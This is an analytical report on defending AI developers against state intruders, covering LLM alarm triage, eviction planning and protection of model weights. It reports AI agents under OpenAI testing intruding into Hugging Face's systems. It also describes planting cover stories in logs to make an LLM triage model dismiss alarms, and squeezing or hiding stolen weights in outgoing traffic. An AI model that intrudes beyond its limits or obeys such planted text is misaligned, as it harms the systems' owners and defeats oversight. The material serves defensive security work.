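A developer could instead have a language model read every event. Anand and colleagues split condensed logs into pieces of 400 lines, and at that size 10 million events a day make 25,000 pieces. In their alert-sorting task, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of 145 harmless pieces from the DARPA exercise. At that rate it would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day, twice as many as the simple detector. A newer model would probably do better, but it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless piece in 2,000 to keep false alarms to a dozen a day.

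*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested several detection methods on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The records cover 1.05 billion events over 58 days, or about 18 million a day, and include the activity of a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker. Detectors that look for unusual logins raised 32,000 alerts a day, because ordinary staff constantly log in to machines they have not used before. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the methods produced only one alert that caught the red team.

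That trial used statistical detectors and a small neural network, so the result does not show that a strong language model would also fail. But it shows how little evidence a single kind of log provides. The red team's logins looked like millions of legitimate ones, and Canale had no second source to compare them with.

### Sorting the alarms

To reduce false alarms, a developer can have a language model read a detector's alerts and pass on only the suspicious ones. Canale tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, with staged attacks that included the theft of model weights. The two language models tested, one of which was the recent Gemini 4, removed about 90% of the false alarms. They also dismissed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the detectors had caught, so analysts would never have heard of those attacks.

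If the same rates applied to the example of 10 million events, analysts would receive about 100 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, and about six of the ten true ones. People can read 106 alarms in a day, so this may well be better than receiving 1,010. But the other four or so true alarms would be marked as harmless, when somebody might otherwise have eventually read them.

Canale got much better results by limiting what the model could decide. A fixed rule sent the most serious alarms straight to people, and the model could dismiss the others only when its reported confidence was high. In three simulations, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. In three further simulations, it missed four.

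Most of the missed attacks never reached the model. The whole system found 88% of attacks of the kinds Canale had tuned its rules for, but only 17% of other kinds. An attack by a state group using an unfamiliar method would be one of those other kinds. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, one of the detection systems found about half as large a share of attacks within the same limit on false alarms. These results come from a simulation that favoured the defender, because every part of the company kept logs.

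### The Hugging Face intrusion

AI has also helped catch a real intruder. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had caused it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the first detection. The company uses language models to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security records, and it noticed the intrusion when several of these signals fitted together. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which would have taken a person about 280 hours to read at one action a minute. According to SecurityBrief UK, the agents helped investigators rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from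 decoys.

This is the best public example of the reply to premise 3 working in practice, although the evidence is mostly the company's own account. AI sorted the alarms and then answered detailed questions about an incident. The sorting also revealed an intruder nobody had been looking for, which is close to a successful hunt.

But the intruder at Hugging Face was extremely noisy. Axios reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and the Cloud Security Alliance lists telltale signs such as many simultaneous or repeated actions. Volt Typhoon, in contrast, sometimes waited several months before returning for passwords. Hugging Face also had a full log of what the intruder did. If states start to use AI agents for their own intrusions, the agents' speed may give them away too, at least until their operators slow them down.

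### Erased and falsified records

No model can read log entries that an intruder has erased, but a strong one might detect that they are missing. Suppose an intruder copies files from a server at three in the morning and then deletes the server's record of his login. If the firewall keeps its own log, that log will still show a connection at that time, and a model that compares the two logs will find a connection without a login. Forged tokens like those the SolarWinds intruders used can leave a similar mismatch, because the mail service records a visit that the login server does not. A simple script can make these comparisons when somebody knows which ones to make, but a model could try many more.

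This works only if the intruder could not reach the second log. If the intruder had administrator rights to both logs, or the developer never kept the firewall's log, the remaining records may be consistent but wrong.

An intruder can also plant false information in logs that a model will later read, because many log entries include text chosen by the person being logged, such as a program's name or the reason for an unusual request. Canale tested whether an attacker could use this text to influence a language model that sorts alarms. Direct orders to treat an event as harmless rarely worked, but plausible cover stories did, such as a claim that a particular team had approved the activity as an urgent repair.

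In the test, a second AI played the attacker. After each attempt it saw only whether the alarm had been dismissed, and it could then try again. A small Gemini model dismissed 22% of the remaining attacks at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that share.

Human analysts also fall for cover stories, but an intruder would usually find it hard to learn which story a particular analyst believes. He can practise on a model if he has a copy of it or can rent a similar one. This is a particular danger for an AI developer whose network he has already entered, because if he steals the weights of the model that guards it, he can test his stories in private as often as he likes. The developer can check each story against a separate source, such as the list of approved repairs, as long as the intruder cannot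 edit that list.

### What better models can change

Several of the weaknesses seen in these tests come from the models or how people use them and may not last long. On the hacked servers in *SecRespond*, detection scores rose from 69.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 79.0% for Opus 4.7, and from 59.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 73.2% for V4 Pro. Most new releases, though not all, were better than the ones before them.

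Better instructions can help as much as a better model. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 a general routine that human experts follow, with no information about the particular servers, and its score for detecting ways an intruder could return rose from 68% to 88%. But the routine can also narrow a search. Another model's detection score on one server fell by 12 points, probably because it stopped looking after completing the routine's steps.

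Chen and colleagues found that the software around the model had a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.42 on multi-step attacks in a simple set-up and 0.73 in a system that collected evidence piece by piece, re-enacted the suspected attack on isolated machines, and corrected its account when the re-enactment did not match the evidence. A developer can build such a system without waiting for its next model.

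Safety filters also limit how well AI can investigate intrusions. Opus 4.7 refused to investigate one of the ten hacked servers, and Fable 5 refused during 5 of its 93 attempts at the competition questions. A model's developer can run a version without those filters on its own network, which gives it an advantage over other defenders.

A better model only partly solves the problem of false alarms. It will mistake fewer harmless events for malicious ones, and it can look up context that a simple detector ignores, such as whether an engineer was on duty that night. But when an intruder uses a real account just as its owner would, the model needs other evidence, and sometimes the quickest way to get it is to ask the owner.

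No model can detect an intruder who left no trace in the surviving records. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an intruder at 30%, and 30% of possible intruders would have left no trace. If a model recognises half of the others, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability from 30% to 22%, by the earlier formula. If it recognises all of them, the probability falls to 11%, and better AI could not lower it further using the same records.

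Now suppose the developer has kept better records, so that only 5% of possible intruders would have left no trace. A model that recognises 90% of the others then lowers the probability to 6%. These numbers are illustrative, but in this example a good model with good records does better than a perfect model with poor ones.

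## How an eviction works and what AI can speed up

A developer can make things worse by trying to shut out an intruder as soon as it finds him in its network. If he has ten ways back in and the developer has found six, closing those six warns him to switch to the other four. Responders therefore plan an eviction before they start it and carry it out in a fixed order. A strong AI model can make some of the steps much faster but hardly affects others.

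### The steps in order

The fullest public procedure is CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021). The agency wrote it for federal agencies where the SolarWinds intruders had gone beyond the first backdoor. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Move all discussion of the response to phones, laptops and accounts outside the network, because an intruder who reads the company's mail would also read the plan.
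2. Decide how far the eviction has to reach. It must cover every machine that shares passwords or trust with an infected one, which may be far more machines than the intruder has visibly used.
3. Map the footholds while giving the intruder no sign that anyone is looking.
4. Prepare clean copies of software, a list of credentials to replace, and the agreement of senior managers to an outage.
5. Disconnect the network from the internet, which cuts off the intruder everywhere at once.
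6. Reset the master key behind the network's logins twice, delete known malware, reload routers and firewalls with the manufacturer's software, and rebuild the machines that the intruder altered.
7. Replace the remaining passwords and secrets, and clean the cloud accounts separately.
8. Check that every step is complete, reconnect, and watch for the intruder's return.

The network stays offline for three to five days. Most password changes come after the rebuilding, presumably so the intruder cannot collect the new passwords. Staff have to leave their computers switched on so the changes reach every machine, which is harder when many work from home. CISA suggests confining any laptop that missed the eviction to a small separate network until somebody has checked it.

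The mapping in step 3 needs the most restraint. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), in joint advice with the cyber agencies of four other countries, tells responders to collect logs and other evidence first and then avoid tipping off the intruder. Perfect secrecy is hard, since CISA's preparations include tightening firewall rules, which an attentive intruder might notice.

An eviction takes much longer than the outage. CISA gave agencies until 16 July 2021, about seven months after the SolarWinds operation became public, or 90 days from any later discovery of the intruders' activity. *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), CISA's note for senior managers, called full eviction "costly, highly challenging, and complex" and suggested hiring specialists.

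### The chance of finding every foothold

An eviction fails if the defender misses a single working foothold. If the defender finds each of n footholds independently with probability q, the chance of finding them all is qⁿ. With ten footholds and a 90% chance of finding each, the defender finds them all only about 35% of the time. Raising the chance for each foothold to 99% increases this to about 90%.

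A second search helps a great deal if it misses footholds independently of the first, because two searches at 90% are then as good as one at 99%. But it may well miss the same ones. Suppose nine of the ten footholds are on monitored machines, where a search finds each one 99% of the time. The tenth is on a machine missing from the company's inventory, and a search finds it only 10% of the time. The average is still about 90%, but the chance of finding all ten is 9%, compared with 35% if each foothold had a 90% chance of being found. A second search that uses the same inventory raises the 9% only to 10%.

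Sygnia's *China-Nexus Threat Group ‘Velvet Ant’ Abuses F5 Load Balancers for Persistence* describes a group, probably working for China, that stayed in a large organisation's network for about three years. Sygnia, a security firm that helped the organisation in late 2023, planned and carried out an eviction. It also set alarms for any attempt to return, and none went off. But the group had left malware dormant for months on old Windows servers that did not run the organisation's security software, and it used those servers to resume its work.

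Sygnia tried again, wiping and reinstalling dozens of machines, retiring many of the old servers, and blocking hundreds of addresses and files linked to the group. Several days later it detected new infections. The commands were coming from a load balancer, a device that spreads traffic across several servers. One team had begun installing it years before for a disaster-recovery project that the organisation never finished. Nobody had searched it, because it was not supposed to be running. It also sat outside the main firewall, so the block on the group's address did not affect it.

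Sygnia eventually removed the group. Its second attempt was far more thorough than most companies could manage, but it failed because one device was missing from everybody's list.

### Acting early or waiting

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, had to decide in 2014 how long to watch an intruder before expelling him. In March a Homeland Security team told OPM that someone was taking data from its network at night. According to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*, OPM then watched the intruder for two months with help from the FBI and the NSA. Jeff Wagner, the agency's director of security operations, later told investigators that by May "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone". By then the intruder had begun recording the keystrokes of database administrators and was nearing the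 files from security-clearance investigations. On 27 May the agency carried out an eviction it called the "Big Bang".

The eviction removed the intruder OPM had been watching but missed a second one. Krebs on Security (2016) reports that the second intruder had signed in on 7 May with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor. That summer the intruder took the clearance files that the Big Bang was meant to protect, then 4.2 million personnel records in December and fingerprints the following March. OPM found the first sign of the second intruder on 15 April 2015, almost eleven months after the eviction.

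This account comes from the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a staff report that the committee's senior Democrat declined to support. The objections CBS News reported concern blame and the role of contractors, not the order of events.

OPM assumed that a good map of one intruder's access showed every intruder's access, which was a more serious mistake than any delay in the eviction. An eviction in April might not have stopped someone who arrived in May with a valid password. Watching the first intruder had probably made the mistake easier to make, because the experts' attention was on the intruder they could see.

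Some invented numbers show how the two risks trade off. Suppose an intruder has ten footholds, and the defender has a 50% chance of knowing about each one when it discovers him. Each week of quiet watching halves the chance that a given foothold is still unmapped, but also gives the intruder a 10% chance of stealing the weights. The last column assumes that an AI model makes the mapping twice as fast, so that each week cuts the chance of missing a foothold to a quarter of what it was.

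| Weeks of watching | All ten found | Weights not yet stolen | Both | Both, with mapping twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 90% | 5% | 24% |
| 3 | 52% | 73% | 38% | 67% |
| 5 | 85% | 59% | 50% | 59% |
| 7 | 96% | 48% | 46% | 48% |

Without the model, the defender does best by acting after five weeks, and has an even chance of a good outcome. With the model, the best time to act is after three weeks, and the chance rises to 67%. This substantial gain comes from speed alone. But if one of the ten footholds is on a device that neither the staff nor the model checks, like the forgotten load balancer, the chance of finding all ten is zero however long the defender waits.

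An incomplete eviction can still be the right choice. If an intruder is about to copy the weights, removing most of their access today may be better than removing all of it after the theft. A response by one organisation may also lead the intruders to hide their access to other networks more carefully, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI.

### What a stronger model shortens

The table goes through the main steps.

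| Step | What a stronger model can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Moving discussion off the network | Very little | Getting clean phones and laptops to staff |
| Mapping footholds | Reading logs, analysing malware, tracing stolen passwords | Waiting for dormant footholds to show activity; getting permission to look at suppliers' machines |
| Preparing | Writing scripts, ordering the steps, rehearsing them on a copy | Agreeing on an outage; buying spare hardware |
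| Cutting off access | Checking that every connection is down | The outage itself |
| Rebuilding and replacing secrets | Producing and testing new configurations | Copying data, restarting machines, reaching laptops that are switched off |
| Watching for a return | Investigating every alarm | The months that have to pass |

The gains in the middle column are real. Hugging Face used models to reconstruct the July 2026 intrusion in hours instead of the usual days. In the Velvet Ant case, Sygnia's investigators found stolen passwords and the group's commands in copies of infected machines' memory. A model could read thousands of such copies.

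Planning an eviction was getting faster even without frontier models. Jermaine Roebuck of CISA said the agency had seen organisations struggle to choose the right steps and put them in the right order. It therefore released a free tool in July 2025. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes it as a planning application plus a database of countermeasures. A defender enters what the intruder has done, in ordinary language if need be, and CISA says the tool produces a tailored plan in minutes, drawing on more than 100 possible actions. The plan is only as complete as the findings the defender enters, so the tool would not have revealed the load balancer to Sygnia.

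Sygnia found the device by recording an infected file server's network connections and noticing an internal address that kept contacting the server. A model that compared such records with the inventory could have flagged the address during the first search, but only if the organisation had already collected the records.

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. Suppose an eviction takes the 90 days that CISA allowed, and that reading, analysis and planning take up 60 of them. A model that does this work ten times as fast reduces the 60 days to six, so the whole eviction takes 36 days. Even if the model did the work instantly, the eviction would still take 30 days.

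Some of the work in those 30 days depends on other organisations. A developer that rents its computing power cannot search the cloud company's management systems without the company's consent. At OPM, the second intruder had used a contractor's credentials, and nine days after the Big Bang someone installed malware on the contractor's own web server. Laura Galante, the former government intelligence official, told CyberScoop that American legal authorities are much harder to use once Chinese hackers are operating from American internet addresses. The law may also require a victim to notify regulators or customers, perhaps before it has finished mapping the intrusion.

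CISA tells responders to keep their plans off any compromised system, but an AI developer's best model normally runs on the developer's own network. If an intruder can read the questions staff put to the model, he can learn which footholds they have found. The developer could run the model on a separate, clean cluster, but copying the weights there would create a second place to steal them from. When Hugging Face was attacked, the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines.

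### Stopping a training cluster

No developer appears to have published what it would cost to stop a frontier training cluster for an eviction. If a cluster has 100,000 AI chips and each costs $2 an hour whether or not it is working, stopping it wastes roughly $4.8 million a day, or $14 million to $24 million over three to five days. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could afford this. Five days is only 2.5% of a 200-day capability lead.

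The cluster might not have to stop. CISA lets an organisation leave clean systems running if it can reliably identify all the compromised ones and take those offline separately. A cluster with its own accounts and no internet connection could therefore keep training while staff rebuilt the office network. But if researchers use the same passwords for both, the eviction has to include the cluster. A developer can make a future eviction much less disruptive by separating the two beforehand.

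Redoing training that the intruder may have tampered with could cost more than the outage. Training programs regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, so a planned stop wastes very little completed work. But if the intruder had been able to edit the training code for the past eight weeks, the developer may not trust any checkpoint from that period, and repeating those eight weeks would cost about $270 million at the same rate. Testing the latest checkpoint for tampering and continuing from it would be far cheaper, but a well-made backdoor might pass the tests.

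Clusters that answer customers' questions are harder to disconnect, because cutting them off from the internet stops the product. A stronger model could plan the restart order, but customers would still have no service while the clusters were offline. Managers would therefore have a reason to postpone the eviction, especially if nobody could promise that it would work.

### Evidence that an intruder has gone

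Responders cannot promise that an intruder is gone, because a dormant intruder can look the same in the records as one who has left, as the carriers' case showed. CISA (2021) said only that its guidance would "reduce the likelihood" that an intruder keeps a foothold. It asked agencies to report after the eviction how much risk they thought remained, and it let senior managers decide whether to reconnect based on their confidence in the work.

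Responders therefore rely on several kinds of evidence together. They check that staff completed every step on every machine, and they compare the software on routers and firewalls with the manufacturer's copies. Knowing how the intruder first got in also helps. Failed logins with old passwords are especially useful because they suggest the intruder tried to return and could not, though he may still have another way in.

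The most common evidence that an eviction worked is a period without alarms. Its value depends on how often an intruder who still had access would connect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its eviction missed a foothold. It then sees nothing for 60 days, using monitoring that would detect any use of a foothold. If the intruder used to connect every day, he has almost certainly lost his access. If he returns only once every nine months, the 60 days had about a 22% chance of including a visit, and the probability of a missed foothold falls only from 30% to 25%. A better model can recognise a visit more reliably, but it can't make the intruder return sooner. CISA advised extended monitoring after SolarWinds because those intruders had shown "extreme patience".

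Decoys can provide clearer evidence. A defender can leave a fake administrator password on a server. No legitimate program or employee has a reason to use it, so anyone who tries it is probably an intruder. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of a story from the technology news site The Register, reports that security chiefs recommended placing such decoys widely after the July 2026 intrusion, mainly to slow and expose AI agents. A careful human intruder who already has a working password may never use a decoy.

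### Rebuilding everything, often

A supporter of the capability lead could object that defenders don't need to search for the intruder's footholds. If AI made it easy to rebuild a whole network from clean copies, a developer could do so every month without even knowing whether there was an intruder. CISA already considers a full rebuild the safest action in many cases where the SolarWinds intruders had taken administrators' credentials. Organisations avoid it because somebody has to work out how each system was set up, write the scripts to recreate it, and repair whatever breaks. Models are increasingly good at this work.

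Hugging Face's experience supports the argument. Its team had trouble telling real malware from harmless test code that the agents had scattered around, so it rebuilt any system it was unsure about, which came to about a third of its infrastructure. Rebuilding was evidently easier than working out what each suspicious file was. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists "immutable infrastructure" among the things that worked, meaning that staff never modify a running server but replace it with a new one built from a standard copy. However, the intrusion had lasted only four days, and the agents had carelessly left encryption keys behind. A patient state intruder would have had time to spread beyond the servers that are easy to replace.

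The benefit of frequent rebuilding depends mostly on the share of footholds it covers. In the earlier model, a network began with an average of four footholds, and after 200 days with no new entry, the chance that none remained was only 9%. If monthly rebuilds also remove every foothold on ordinary servers, and three-quarters of footholds are there, that chance rises to 55%. If rebuilding covers 95% of footholds, it rises to 89%. Rebuilding daily instead of monthly would not improve either figure, but it would give an intruder less time on each server.

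Reinstalling a system leaves some footholds in place, such as firmware implants, stolen passwords and user accounts copied to the new system. AI models could help defenders cover more of the network by checking each account and finding forgotten devices, which would be a better use of them than rebuilding the same servers more often.

A rebuilt server also has the same unknown flaws as the old one. Google Cloud, summarising its *M-Trends 2026* report, estimates that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch is released. An intruder who can exploit such a flaw can re-enter a server soon after each rebuild. The capability lead helps here, because a developer that finds and fixes flaws first can prevent intruders from using them to re-enter rebuilt servers.

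Automatic rebuilding also gives an intruder a new target: the standard copy from which a developer builds all its servers. If he can edit that copy, each monthly rebuild installs his backdoor on every server, much as the SolarWinds updates carried one to 18,000 organisations. If an AI agent has permission to change the copy and start a rebuild, anyone who controls the agent's account can do the same. The developer would need to keep the copy on a separate system and have two people approve every change, which makes rebuilding slower and somewhat more expensive.

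## Protecting weights when an intruder may remain

A developer that cannot prove an intruder has gone can assume he is still there and arrange its systems so that he cannot copy the weights, whatever passwords or accounts he holds. It does not need to find every foothold to do this. RAND makes the same assumption at the third of its five levels of protection, where defenders have to expect attackers to have access that nobody knew about.

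### What a stolen model does to the lead

Suppose a developer's newest model is six months ahead of anything a certain state can run, and the state has a foothold in the developer's network. If the intruder copies the weights in the first week, the lead over that state lasts a week at most. The state can then use the developer's own model to search the developer's software for flaws. The next model restores the lead, unless the intruder copies that one too.

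Running one stolen copy takes little hardware. If one AI chip holds 100 gigabytes in memory, 20 chips can hold a 2-terabyte model, so a few dozen should be enough to run it. Searching for flaws on the scale of Project Glasswing would take far more chips, and China's shortage of computing power would matter there. But an intelligence service has no paying customers, so it can give all its chips to the work it cares about most.

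Preventing theft of the weights does not stop an intruder from using the model on the developer's systems. The contractors who obtained an Anthropic API key had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web. Anthropic could cut off that access, but a developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its weights.

### People, machines and encryption

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access to the weights. At level 3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could copy them. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted the number of people with any access reduced to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

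Having fewer authorised people lowers the risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that each one has a 1% chance of working for a state or using a laptop that a state controls. The chance that at least one is compromised is 63% with 100 people and 18% with 20. If every copy also needs a second person's approval, the state must compromise two of the 20, and the chance falls below 2%. The real risks would not be independent, because a state chooses its targets deliberately, but a second approval would still make its task much harder.

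The next measure is to keep the weights on separate machines that run very little software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes "weight enclaves" inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet. Only programs that need the weights run in an enclave, and only after staff have tested and signed them. An intruder who controls the office mail server then has no direct route to the weights.

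Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage. But a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of that computer could then copy them from its memory. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. In the form that RAND recommends, it works as follows:

1. A protected area of the chip creates a key that never leaves it.
2. The weights stay encrypted with that key everywhere else.
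3. The protected area decrypts them only for a program that the developer has checked and signed.
4. That program can send out the model's answers, but not the weights or the key.

An intruder who controls everything in the server except the chip sees only encrypted data. Attestation lets the developer check the chip before sending it any weights.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this approach was worth pursuing, though it was not ready for production in 2024. It still had gaps in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and that chipmakers do not claim the protection withstands physical attacks. Approved operations that are harmless alone might also leak data when combined.

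### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a frontier model makes it hard to steal quickly. A model of 2 terabytes, for example, consists of 16 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it is

time = size / rate

At 100 megabits a second, an intruder could copy a 2-terabyte model in about 44 hours, which is less than a weekend. At 1 megabit a second, the same copy would take about 185 days.

A slower theft gives the developer more time to notice. If monitoring has a 1% chance each day of catching the transfer, it catches the 44-hour theft about 2% of the time and the 185-day theft about 84% of the time.

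The limit should be in hardware, because an intruder with an administrator's account can change a software setting but cannot make a slow cable faster. A hardware limit also works without monitoring, which is useful because, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns, ordinary monitoring may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre.

Compression weakens the limit on outgoing data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimated from tests on small models that a thief could shrink weights 16 to 100 times, which would cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. A thief may not need all the weights, since RAND thought that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least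 ten times smaller than they are.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time with RAND's tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 19 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND level 5) | 40 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the weights' size a year (RAND level 4) | 20 years | 2 years |

The level 5 figure also covers drives and paper documents, and several people have to approve each transfer, so it is stricter than it looks beside the level 4 figure. RAND concedes that limits of this kind may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

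The limit is hardest to apply to a model that serves customers, because its answers have to be sent out. If a cluster produces a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, the answers alone need 32 megabits a second. An intruder who could hide weights in a tenth of that traffic would need about 58 days to send 2 terabytes.

A developer can reduce this risk by checking that outgoing answers come from the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with a limit on outgoing data and a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. Anthropic has a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, and runs it on the systems that serve its customers. Anthropic built it mainly to detect whether someone had altered or replaced the model.

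RAND's experts were sharply divided over limiting how much data a system can send out. Some considered such limits extremely useful, with almost no side effects, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different machines in mind. A training cluster can do most of its work while sending out little data, but a cluster that serves millions of customers has to send out a lot.

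A limit on cables does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore ban wireless devices from rooms with access to the protected network, put interlocking doors at every entrance, and require two authorised people to be present at all times.

### RAND's five levels

Each of RAND's levels includes all the requirements of the levels below it. Level 1 is ordinary good practice, such as two-step logins and a record of who opened the weights. The table lists some requirements of the top three levels.

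| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers it should stop | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading state groups in standard operations | The most capable states in top-priority operations |
| Protection of the weights | Limited access for a limited number of people | Separate machines, hardware limits on all output, confidential computing | A completely isolated network, or a tamperproof device that cannot output the weights |
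| Security staff | At least two dozen, or 5% of all staff if that is more | About 100 | A further team that searches for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An independent layer of security should hold even if every other layer fails. If the layers are independent and a state has an even chance of breaking each one, it gets through four about 6% of the time and through eight about 0.4% of the time. But an intruder who already controls an administrator's account may be able to weaken several layers at once, in which case those layers are not independent.

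In 2024 RAND wrote that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. At the extremes, some thought level 3 was enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Work on level 5 has since become more concrete. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, published the draft by Thiergart and colleagues a year later. The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgments include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, which does not mean they endorse it.

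Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in AI and security what mattered most. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamperproof module for weights eighth. RAND had known of no such module in 2024, and Gekker and colleagues still list it as something to design and build. (Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, but the technical priorities resemble RAND's earlier ones.)

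American government standards are at an earlier stage. In July, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a workshop that included talks on a level 3 standard from RAND and on the level 5 draft. Later that month, NIST published its own draft analysis of threats and gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), for public comment.

### Where the developers stand

Anthropic has published the most detail on how it protects its weights. Its February 2026 risk report lists limits on outgoing data, a requirement that a second employee approve access to weights, and a rule that staff devices run only approved software. People with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic wrote that the data limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect, but did not claim that they prevent one. State attackers using new chains of previously unknown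 flaws were out of scope in February and remained so in August.

Anthropic's view of isolated networks changed during 2026. In May it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years and postponed a small trial so that staff could work on general hardening, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and was measuring how much they slowed people down. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but had not focused on the accompanying physical security.

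Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 July 2027 for most of a long list of security improvements. It also says it is plausible that the company's models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic may therefore have the models most worth stealing before most of these improvements are in place.

Less is publicly known about the other developers, apart from the December security reviews that covered OpenAI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that programs reach the weights only through a narrow, hardened interface. This is good advice, but it does not show how well Google protects its own weights.

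### A new facility or a retrofit

A developer can add these protections to its existing network or build a new, isolated facility. A retrofit can start at once but keeps the old machines and accounts, along with any footholds an intruder has in them. A new facility starts with new machines and no user accounts, so passwords stolen from the old network and tunnels hidden in its routers are useless there.

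But even if an intruder has no foothold in the new building on the day it opens, the code, equipment and people brought in could provide one. Engineers might copy over training code in which an intruder hid a backdoor two years earlier. An administrator might set up the first servers from a laptop that the intruder also controls. The company that maintains the cooling at the old site might send the same technicians to the new one, and an employee whom a state has recruited might ask for a transfer.

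Isolating a network from the internet makes a foothold brought in from outside less useful, because the intruder cannot contact it over the internet. The foothold can still do damage, as the Stuxnet worm did when it sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Press reports that RAND cites trace the worm's arrival to hacked suppliers and a recruited insider.

A developer can reduce the risk by issuing new laptops that never touch the old network and by reviewing all code before it enters. Thiergart and colleagues also want incoming data to wait in a physically separate area until it has passed automated checks, with people reviewing whatever those checks flag. They admit the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

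The greater difficulty is time, because secure data centres take years to build while models improve in months, as Arnold argued in 2025. He wants the government to audit data centres and vet their staff. A facility that opens in 2028 will not protect the models of 2026 and 2027, so developers have to retrofit existing facilities to protect those. It makes sense to limit outgoing data and access now while starting on the new building.

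### Research ideas

The limits that protect weights do little to protect the ideas behind them. Ten pages of notes on a new training method come to about 30,000 characters, or 240,000 bits. At 1 megabit a second, the notes take about a quarter of a second to send, compared with 185 days for the weights.

A state that is short of chips would gain a lot from stealing better training methods, which would let it do more with the chips it has. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The state would still have to train a model, though, so stolen methods would usually end a lead more slowly than stolen weights.

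The ideas are also in many more places, including code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could get them. The experts they consulted rated routes through people, such as a casual remark at a conference, as highly feasible even for amateurs.

The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. One team might know how a company prepares its training data and another how it adjusts the model after training, and only a handful of people would know both. An intruder in one researcher's account would then get only part of the method.

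Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for ideas, to match those for weights. The first two are mostly standard company practice. The top two could require isolated offices, strict vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and might need government support. They leave it to each developer to decide which ideas are worth this much protection. A developer could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas, but it would have to accept that a state already inside could learn much of what the developer's researchers know.

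### What a capability lead adds, and what isolation costs

A defender with a more capable model can use that lead better for containment than for threat hunting, because containment does not depend on old logs. A model that is good at breaking into systems should also be good at finding ways to get data out. At level 4, RAND wants software inside the protected area to keep trying to send data to the internet, so that staff learn of any gap. A strong model could try many more routes, using a worthless file in place of the weights.

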